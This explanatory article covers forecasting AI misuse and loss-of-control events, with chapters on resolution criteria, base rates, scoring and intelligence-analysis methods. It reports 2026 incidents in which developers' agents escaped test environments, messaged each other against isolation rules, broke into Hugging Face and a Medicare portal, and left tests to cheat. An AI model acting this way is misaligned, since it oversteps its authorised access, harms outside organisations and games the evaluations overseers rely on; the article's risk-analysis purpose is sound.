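# Forecasting AI misuse and loss-of-control events over the next weeks to few years

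## What is being forecast, and over what period?

In AI risk research, a short-horizon forecast is a probability that a defined harmful event involving an AI system will happen within a stated period, from a few weeks to about five years. The system may be publicly released or still being tested by the company that built it. Developers deciding whether to release a model work on this timescale, as do regulators and the security staff of organisations that a model might attack. Their decisions already depend on how likely they think the event is. A forecast states that likelihood as a number that people can check later.

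Such a forecast has four parts: an event, a period, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome, which forecasters call the resolution criteria. In an invented example, a forecaster writes, "There is a 30% chance that, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, an AI agent run by its own developer gains unauthorised access to a government computer system. The answer is yes if the developer or the government confirms the access in a public statement by 31 December 2027." (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on a computer without a person directing each one.) The claim could never turn out false if it had no period. The rule is needed because two people could otherwise read the same news story and disagree about whether the event had happened. The example allows six months after the period ends for a confirmation because events in 2026 show that a shorter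 wait would miss real cases.

Much of the better-known forecasting about AI addresses questions other than misuse and loss of control, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, covers forecasts of AGI, which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In the large expert survey it cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. The date for the full automation of labour in the same survey was 2116. Rewording the question without changing the definition can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Even a precise date for a capability would not settle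 whether misuse or loss of control will occur in the next weeks to few years, because people can do harm with a system far short of general intelligence, and a very capable system may never get the access it would need to do harm.

Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction usually look decades ahead, and experts dispute them sharply. Scenarios describe how something could happen and may attach no probability to it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trace several paths by which society might lose control of AI systems and state that they do not estimate how likely any of them is. They do argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, but this claim has no time limit, so no outcome in 2027 or 2030 could count against it. Scenarios can still be useful without probabilities, since defence planners,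 as Sarma and colleagues point out, prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. But planners with a limited budget and a deadline have to choose between contingencies, and probabilities help them do so.

### Misuse and loss of control

The forecasts cover two classes of event. In a misuse event, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as when a criminal group has a model carry out a break-in. In a loss-of-control event, an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators fail, temporarily or permanently, to prevent, contain or reverse what it does. The damage can look the same, but the two differ in whether a person intended it, and they call for different evidence. A forecaster of misuse has to ask who wants to do harm and what stops them, while a forecaster of loss of control studies how a model behaves and how closely its operators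 watch it.

The second definition includes losses of control that last only "for a time", but other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Stix and colleagues compare two that came out of long consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding system that wiped a company's production database, despite explicit instructions to change nothing, arguably meets the European definition, but it doesn't meet the report's because people easily regained control. For the same year, a forecaster could honestly give loss of control a 95% probability under the European definition and 1% under the report's.

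Their remedy is to speak of degrees. They place events on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. This yields three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
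- Strict loss of control: harm of the greatest severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They warn that none of their boundaries is exact. Because they use one estimate of economic cost for both axes, their chart cannot show an event that causes little economic damage but is very hard to stop.

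The 130 works searched for loss-of-control scenarios lean heavily towards catastrophe. They contained 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost for, ranging from about $30 billion to about $550 trillion. All 12 lie above the line between deviation and bounded loss of control, while the events that have happened so far appear to lie below it.

### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had carried out an intrusion into part of its production systems from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but it referred to an "attacker" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Anyone classifying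 the event that week would have called it misuse.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and the models had left the test environment and broken into a real company to look for help with the test. Nobody had told them to do this, so the event was a loss of control rather than misuse. A forecasting question about misuse that closed on 20 July would probably have wrongly included it.

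OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. The main intrusion began on 11 July and widened on 12 July. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff connected what they found to Hugging Face's report. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, says the company learned that it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. By this account, OpenAI found out nine days after the intrusion began. Yet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what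 this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work inside OpenAI on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. The three investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The report is the best independent evidence on the case, but the investigators acknowledge its limits. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July, and they relied on AI tools because there was too much material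 for three people to read. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that the text discloses any omission important to their conclusions.

Descriptions of the incident also kept changing after the first announcement. In July OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An update of 28 July added that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident. A forecast question about the models' motive or the number of victims could have had a different answer in August than in July.

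The second case took far longer to surface. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, and on 18 June (19 June in Australia) the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), working from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach to the public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal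 held aggregated figures and no patient histories, and that Australia's systems had not detected the intrusion.

Suppose somebody had asked in March 2026 whether a developer's agent would break into a government system by the end of June, with confirmation required by 31 July. Based on this case, the true answer was yes, but the question would have closed as no because the break-in had not been confirmed by the deadline.

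Three other developers have disclosed, in less detail, incidents in which their agents got into outside systems. Anthropic is one of them, according to Jose and Thomas, who give no date. The Decoder, a news site, cites METR as saying that Anthropic had also reported agents leaving their test environments to cheat on tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable’*, Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a security test, after a setup error. That article calls for some caution, because it places the Medicare break-in a month later than the other sources do. For Google, Jose and Thomas confirm only that the company has disclosed such an incident. A Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, adds that the Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test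 in May 2026, but it names no source. None of these accounts gives the date when the company discovered the incident, so the delay between event and discovery, which a forecaster would want to know, is reliably known only for the two OpenAI cases.

All of these fit the definition of loss of control used here, and judging by the harm disclosed so far, they look like deviations, though even that classification requires a judgement about what to count. For example, OpenAI delayed major training runs after the July intrusion, and anyone writing a forecasting question around the $1.4 billion threshold would have to decide whether to include the cost of such a delay.

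### Base rates and scoring

A base rate is how often events of a chosen class have happened in the past. For the invented question from the start, about a developer's agent breaking into a government system within six months, the count is one, because Jose and Thomas describe the Medicare case as possibly the first known instance. If such events arrive independently and at a steady rate of *r* a month, the chance of at least one in *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The rate depends on when the record starts, and the formula does not determine which start date is right. A record from January through September 2026 has one event in nine months, which gives a 49% chance over a six-month period. If the record starts in January 2023 instead, it has one event in 45 months, which gives 12%.

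The choice of which class of events to count matters as much. Albanese said the agent's activity may have affected three more government health sites, so the count could be four if each site counts separately, or one if a single run of the agent counts once. A wider class has many more recorded cases. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, though most incidents in so wide a class may be much milder than a break-in.

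Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of fifty events is well calibrated at that level if about ten of them happen; if twenty-five happen, the forecasts were far too low. Calibration is hard to judge from a few forecasts. Five independent events that each have a 20% chance will all fail to happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so seeing none of them happen is little evidence of whether the forecaster was right to say 20% or should have said 5%. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on when general intelligence will arrive, but short-horizon questions resolve soon enough to build up a record.

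The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 30% every time scores 0.49 on each of those three and 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. Another forecaster who said 80% for the three and 10% for the rest averages 0.019. The score is less informative when events are rare and none happens. A forecast of 1% then scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, a tiny difference given that one forecaster thinks the event is five times as likely as the other does.

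## How is a feared event turned into a question that can be answered later?

A question's resolution criteria have to specify whose AI system counts, how much harm is enough, what part the AI must have played, what period the question covers, who decides the outcome, and whether the deadline applies to the event itself or to its becoming public. Each choice changes the probability, often by a lot.

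### The system, the act and the actor

"AI system" can mean a model's weights alone, the model plus the software that lets it use tools, or the whole deployed service. A forecaster needs to know which is meant, because a model with no network access can't break into other computers. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a model it considered unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell which of the three meanings applied.

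The question must also define the act carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, asks whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this an even chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. If the question had asked about restricting access to a model, the directive would probably have settled it as yes. Forecasters who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate the use of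 a model rather than its publication, and the directive fits that argument well. But a foreign company that relied on Fable 5 still lost access, so the narrower question was a poor guide for its planning.

A question can separate misuse from loss of control by specifying whether people direct the AI's actions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an earlier study from the same institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups for the chance that by 2030 an AI system "autonomously and intentionally" changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election. This wording excludes interference that people direct. The groups' medians were 2% and 0.3%. The summary of the results omits this condition and mentions only AI having heavily influenced an election, so the numbers would seem strangely low to anyone who read only the summary.

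Another of their questions is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy a system of its own that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system seeks power in one of several listed ways, including hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face intrusion appears to meet the power-seeking condition, but a judge could reasonably decide either way on whether OpenAI's delay of its training runs was an attempt to disable a system.

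### How much harm is enough

The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has two thresholds. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave a 75% chance to an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 25% to one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The first forecast is from January 2025 and pooled 135 forecasters, while the second is from December 2024 and pooled 36, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. By October 2025 the forecast for the higher threshold had risen to 40%.

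Most such thresholds join deaths and money with an "or", so the writer sets, knowingly or not, how much damage is as bad as one death. *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses an explicit single scale on which a thousand deaths equal a billion dollars, or $1 million per death. Other thresholds imply very different rates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pairs more than a million deaths with losses of $100 billion or more at the top of its five-level severity scale, which implies about $100,000 per death.

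| Question or scale | Deaths | Damage | Implied damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| *[Carlini questions]* scale | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

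Suppose a faulty AI signalling system causes a rail crash that kills 60 people and does $200 million of damage. The Institute's question resolves as yes and Metaculus's lower one as no. If a faulty AI system at a bank instead costs the economy $50 billion and kills nobody, the two answers are reversed, so neither question has the higher threshold overall. When a question can resolve as yes on either of two conditions, its probability depends mostly on the condition that is easier to meet. This also affects how to read a headline result. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Any of a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a collapse of democratic norms qualifies as catastrophic.

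"Damage" needs a definition. Partway through their study, Rosenberg and colleagues had to clarify that they meant economic damage of the sort found in lists of costly disasters, not a fall in a company's market value. DeepMind's safety case left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

### What part the AI must have played

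The Metaculus questions count only harm precipitated by an AI malfunction, so they exclude crimes committed with an AI system that works as intended. Rosenberg and colleagues used a wider test, under which AI caused an event if more than 80% of a chosen panel believes the event would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. In their examples, drone attacks in Ukraine do not count, since similar violence was possible without AI, but a terrorist using AI to build a much deadlier biological weapon does. The Carlini question is stricter in another way, because it requires AI to be the primary cause, roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault.

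As AI spreads into ordinary software, more disasters will meet the test "would not have happened without AI", even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents already argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. A test that requires AI to be the primary cause is less affected by this problem, but it gives judges more room to disagree about whether an event qualifies.

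Vague wording makes a question harder to resolve. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required the attack to use large language models "in some important way". It resolved as no at the end of 2024. If criminals had carried out a large attack with emails written by a chatbot, forecasters would have argued over whether that use was "important".

### How long the period runs

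An event is more likely over a longer period, and published figures often cover a longer period than the reader needs. In an October 2025 copy of another Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, bettors gave 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. Someone planning for 2027 alone needs the chance that the incident happens that year if it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, which is (45 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 27%. Similarly, the Institute's median expert gave its major harm event a 62% chance by 2050, but put only a quarter of that chance before 2031, or roughly 16%.

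A question can also limit how long the event lasts. The Carlini question and the "warning shot" questions of Rosenberg and colleagues require the harm to occur within a three-day period, so fraud spread over a year does not qualify, however large the total. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two unsolved problems: how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. These problems matter most for questions about the number of incidents.

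### Who decides, and when the news must be out

A good source for resolving a question is one that both sides would accept before knowing the answer and that measures the thing in question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a warning to AI forecasters that newspapers sometimes print a figure quite different from the one in the resolution criteria. For questions with no natural source, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would settle them by judgement, but forecasters would then have to predict the council's decision as well as the event.

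People can still dispute what a question's criteria mean when it names an evaluator. In one question, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary objected that one reading of the criteria was much harder to meet than the rest and would take a human team of engineers.

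Databases and laws differ on whether an incident has to be public. The AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents to authorities. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its clause on loss of control applies only when somebody dies or is hurt. A break-in like those of 2026 could fall outside that clause. Even if an incident is reported to an authority, the report may not become public, so a forecaster cannot assume it will settle the question.

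A delay in disclosure can nearly halve the chance that a question resolves yes. Suppose a break-in is equally likely on any day of a 181-day period and the news takes 98 days to come out, as it did in the Medicare case. If the question closes on the last day, only break-ins from the first 83 days can produce a yes. By the steady-rate formula given earlier, a 40% chance of at least one break-in becomes about a 21% chance of a yes. With a ten-day delay, as in the Hugging Face case, the chance of a yes would be 38%. Neither figure accounts for break-ins that nobody discovers or discloses.

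### Choosing questions that bear on a larger dispute

A clear question may still not be worth asking, and Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure which questions are. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (generalists with strong records on earlier questions), and eleven were concerned about the risk. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of those who lowered their estimates cited the political reaction to AI that spring rather than the sceptics' arguments.

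The participants' main task was to find cruxes: questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about 2100. About 250 ideas became 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. To rank them, the researchers calculated a value of information. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* a yes on the crux. The value is

P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

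where D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) measures how far a belief moves from *q* to *p*. In their example, Alice puts catastrophe at 20% and the crux at 35%. A yes would move her to 28% and a no to 15.7%. With logarithms to base ten the value is 0.0045, about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. By their standards this is a good question.

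The formula gives low scores to questions whose outcome is already expected and to questions about very unlikely events. The concerned group thought it 80% likely that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, but their median estimate of catastrophe was 21% whether or not it did, so they would learn nothing from the answer. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% after two escalating disasters caused by AI, but they gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance. The METR question was among the best at reducing disagreement between the two sides, but it would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

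These rankings are fragile. Each group had eleven people, and resampling showed that much of the order among the sceptics' questions was noise. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe, given a yes on the escalating disasters, was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's work on a fuller version. People's expectations also affect how they read a question. If asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a worried participant may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic imagines something that counts as a yes only on a technicality. The two can then appear to disagree when they have imagined different events. The measure also favours questions that are informative about 2100, so it may give a low rank to one that a hospital's security staff badly need answered by next month.

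A 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, built its forecasting questions around policy. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, varying how fast AI advances and whether companies and countries cooperate. Experts then named developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the group listed US government policies and joint actions by AI companies, and turned these into forecasting questions. The question on AI hardware policies, for example, compared a 51% with a 68% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. Such questions are closer to what a decision-maker needs, but only five or six people answered each one on average, and Metaculus itself rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate.

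The workshop also avoided having to measure harm by defining a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that draws a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Anyone can check whether such a statement was made, but whether a disaster qualifies then depends partly on politics. The Australian prime minister's announcement of the Medicare breach would not count, however much harm the breach did, because Australia is not one of the five.

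### A worked question

Here is a six-month question, written with hindsight so that it can be tested against the 2026 incidents: "Between 1 February and 31 July 2026, will an AI agent run by the company that developed it enter another organisation's computer system without permission?" The resolution criteria follow.

- The agent counts if the company's staff or automated processes started it, for a test or for ordinary work. Customers' agents do not count.
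- No person told the agent to enter that organisation's systems.
- Entry means reading non-public files, changing data or running commands. Failed attempts do not count.
- There is no minimum damage.
- The date of first entry, in Coordinated Universal Time, decides whether the event falls in the period.
- A public statement by the developer, the organisation or a government settles the answer if it appears by 31 January 2027. If statements conflict, the latest one before that date prevails.

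The table takes each of the two OpenAI cases on its own and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the wording | Medicare portal, 18 June | Hugging Face, 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Period runs from January to June | Yes | No |
| Entry must be public by 31 July | No | Yes |
| Agent must have escaped from a test environment | No | Yes |
| Organisation must be a government body | Yes | No |
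| A person must have directed the attack | No | No, though it looked like yes until 21 July |
| At least $1 billion of damage | No | Dispute: does the cost of delayed training count? |
| At least two organisations entered | Dispute: three more health sites were only possibly affected | Dispute: is using accounts on four other services entry? |

The rule that the latest statement prevails handles the Hugging Face case, which looked like misuse at first. The time-zone rule doesn't change the result here, but it could decide whether a break-in on the last night of the period counts. The Medicare break-in, for example, fell on different dates in the United States and Australia.

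The other developers' incidents are harder to settle. The details of Google's incident come only from an unsourced news item, so it could not settle the question until Google or one of the affected companies made a dated statement. Meta's incident followed a setup error in a security test, and the answer depends on what the error was. If it merely left the network open, the answer is yes, provided the date fits. If it gave the model a real company's address as its target, then somebody did tell the model to enter those systems, by mistake, and the second criterion makes the answer no. Changing "told" to "knowingly told" would fix this flaw in the criteria.

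## How do analysts state how likely an event is and how sure they are?

Once a question has clear criteria, an analyst can answer it with a single number, such as 20%. But readers can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from years of records or from a guess about a system nobody has used before. Intelligence agencies therefore ask their analysts to state both how likely the event is and how sound the basis for that judgement is. They call the second analytic confidence.

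### The two yardsticks

British and American intelligence agencies state likelihood in words, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that most intelligence judgements have no quantitative data behind them, so "55%" would look more precise than it is. Fixed ranges also make it harder for analysts to write that something "might" happen without committing to how likely it is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, sets out the American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203.

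| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance or odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
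| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

British analysts call an event with a 40% chance a "realistic possibility", while American analysts call it "unlikely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates a 7% chance has to round up or down. The scale also has no term for exactly 50%. Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

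Both countries rate confidence as low, moderate or high. British analysts choose a level based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. High confidence means that these factors firmly support the stated probability, so new information probably won't change it much. Low confidence means that the support is weak or the situation is unstable, and the probability could soon change a lot. Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst can, for example, have high confidence that an event has a 20% chance of happening.

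Readers often confuse likelihood with confidence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can sound as if an attack were nearly impossible, and ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. However, ODNI does not define the confidence levels. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University found in a paper completed in 2019 that agencies disagreed about the criteria. All of the agencies gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. "Moderate" seemed to have become the default level, and if so, readers can learn little from it.

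The NIU researchers' deeper complaint was that the same facts determine both the probability and the confidence. In their invented example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because nobody with poor evidence is entitled to be almost certain. Weak evidence should already have moved the probability away from the extremes, so a reader who sees "low confidence" next to 20% should not lower the 20% to account for it again.

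### Two forecasts of 20%

If the probability already reflects the evidence, it may seem that confidence adds nothing. Two invented forecasts show what it adds.

A retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds in ten similar shops. Over ten months, or 100 shop-months, the agent issued refunds it wasn't authorized to issue in 20 shop-months. An analyst estimates a 20% chance that this will happen in a particular shop next month, and has high confidence in that estimate.

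A hospital is about to let a new model manage its appointments, which no hospital has done before. In the developer's tests, the model sometimes cancelled bookings without permission. The analyst estimates a 38% chance of unauthorised cancellations in a given month if the model behaves the same way in real work, and a 2% chance if it misbehaved only because it recognised that it was being tested. The analyst has no reason to favour either explanation, so they average the two estimates and report a 20% chance with low confidence.

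Anyone betting only on next month should treat the two forecasts alike. They come apart as soon as time passes.

| | Shop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance next month | 20% | 20% |
| New monthly chance after one month with an incident | 21% | 36% |
| New monthly chance after one quiet month | 20% | 16% |
| New monthly chance after six quiet months | 19% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one incident in twelve months | 92% | 61% |

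The retailer would learn almost nothing from another month of records, so it may as well decide now whether the refunds are tolerable. The hospital can learn a great deal at little expense, for example by having a clerk approve every cancellation for the first few months, and it should avoid commitments that it can't reverse. The last row matters when extending a monthly forecast to a year. The retailer's chance of an event compounds almost as if the months were independent. At the hospital, the risk in all twelve months depends on the same unknown fact about the model, so there is a good chance that nothing happens in any of them.

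### Checking the assumptions

Agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to bring an analyst's reasoning into the open. The simplest is the key assumptions check, which an analyst can do alone in an hour:

1. Write down the judgement in one sentence.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including what seems too obvious to mention.
3. Ask of each item what evidence supports it and in what circumstances it would be false.
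4. Mark each as well supported, supported with reservations, or unsupported.
5. Work out what happens to the judgement if an unsupported item is false, and what sign would reveal it.

Suppose a firm that sells software to hospitals finds that an AI agent copied files from its server. Its security team writes, "Criminals used an AI agent to steal our files." This assumes that a person directed the agent, which nobody has shown, and that the agent wasn't the firm's own, which the team can check in its logs. If no person directed the agent, the event was a loss of control, and the firm should call AI developers as well as the police. Hugging Face's staff were in a similar position when they reported an "attacker" in July 2026.

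ODNI tells analysts to state explicitly any assumption their argument depends on, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. Under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, analysts "may" state such an assumption and should understand what follows if it is wrong. Readers of a UK assessment may therefore have to identify these assumptions themselves.

### Weighing rival explanations

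In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the significant evidence, then rates in a matrix how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst then removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely. Finally, the analyst tests how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports the result, and names future observations that would change it.

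For the stolen hospital files, a matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Criminals directed the agent | Agent escaped from a developer's test | Firm's own agent went astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked day and night without a pause (removed) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| No ransom demand after two weeks | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| It searched for files about AI tests | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| It connected from outside with a stolen password | +2 | +1 | −2 |
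| No developer has reported a stray agent | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The escaped-agent explanation scores highest, but only narrowly. Without the evidence of a search for files about AI tests, it ties with the criminal explanation at −1, so the team should check that it read those logs correctly. The team should also give little weight to developers' silence, because OpenAI took a long time to recognise its own agents' break-ins.

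The procedure does not account for how common each explanation was to begin with. Suppose that criminals have been behind such intrusions 18 times as often as escaped test agents, and that the evidence in the matrix is 7.5 times as probable if an agent escaped as it is if criminals were responsible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives odds of 18 to 7.5, or 2.4 to 1, in favour of criminals, even though the matrix alone favours an escaped agent.

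### Does the technique make analysts more accurate?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this technique (ACH) on fifty trainee analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half learned ACH in a half-day session and used it, while the rest worked however they liked and took the training afterwards. All fifty had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of twelve traits was in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46%.

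Of the analysts using ACH, 36% picked that tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Random guessing would give 25%. ACH did change how analysts worked. Of the 25 who used it, 23 considered all the evidence, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with one. But only 12% of them used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained analysts, the fault one would expect from the matrix. Nine of the 25 also reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix.

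The fifty analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, and these results were published separately. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the sums averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. That difference could be chance. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards improved accuracy far more than the training did. Making each analyst's figures sum to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and then averaging the adjusted figures across all fifty brought the total reduction to 61%.

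Defenders of ACH can reply that the test was artificial, because real evidence is ambiguous and sometimes planted, whereas the tribe task supplied exact figures. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, make the same point about earlier evaluations, which had used numerical evidence assumed to be perfectly accurate. Dhami and colleagues answer that a technique that fails on a clear problem is unlikely to do better on an ambiguous one. This is persuasive when the difficulty is weighing evidence, but less so when it is thinking of the right explanation. The tribe task gave everyone the four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 participants listed them all, so it could hardly show whether ACH helps analysts notice a hypothesis they would have missed. In the week after Hugging Face's disclosure, the explanation that mattered was the escaped test agent,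 and a team that never listed it could not have found it by scoring other hypotheses carefully.

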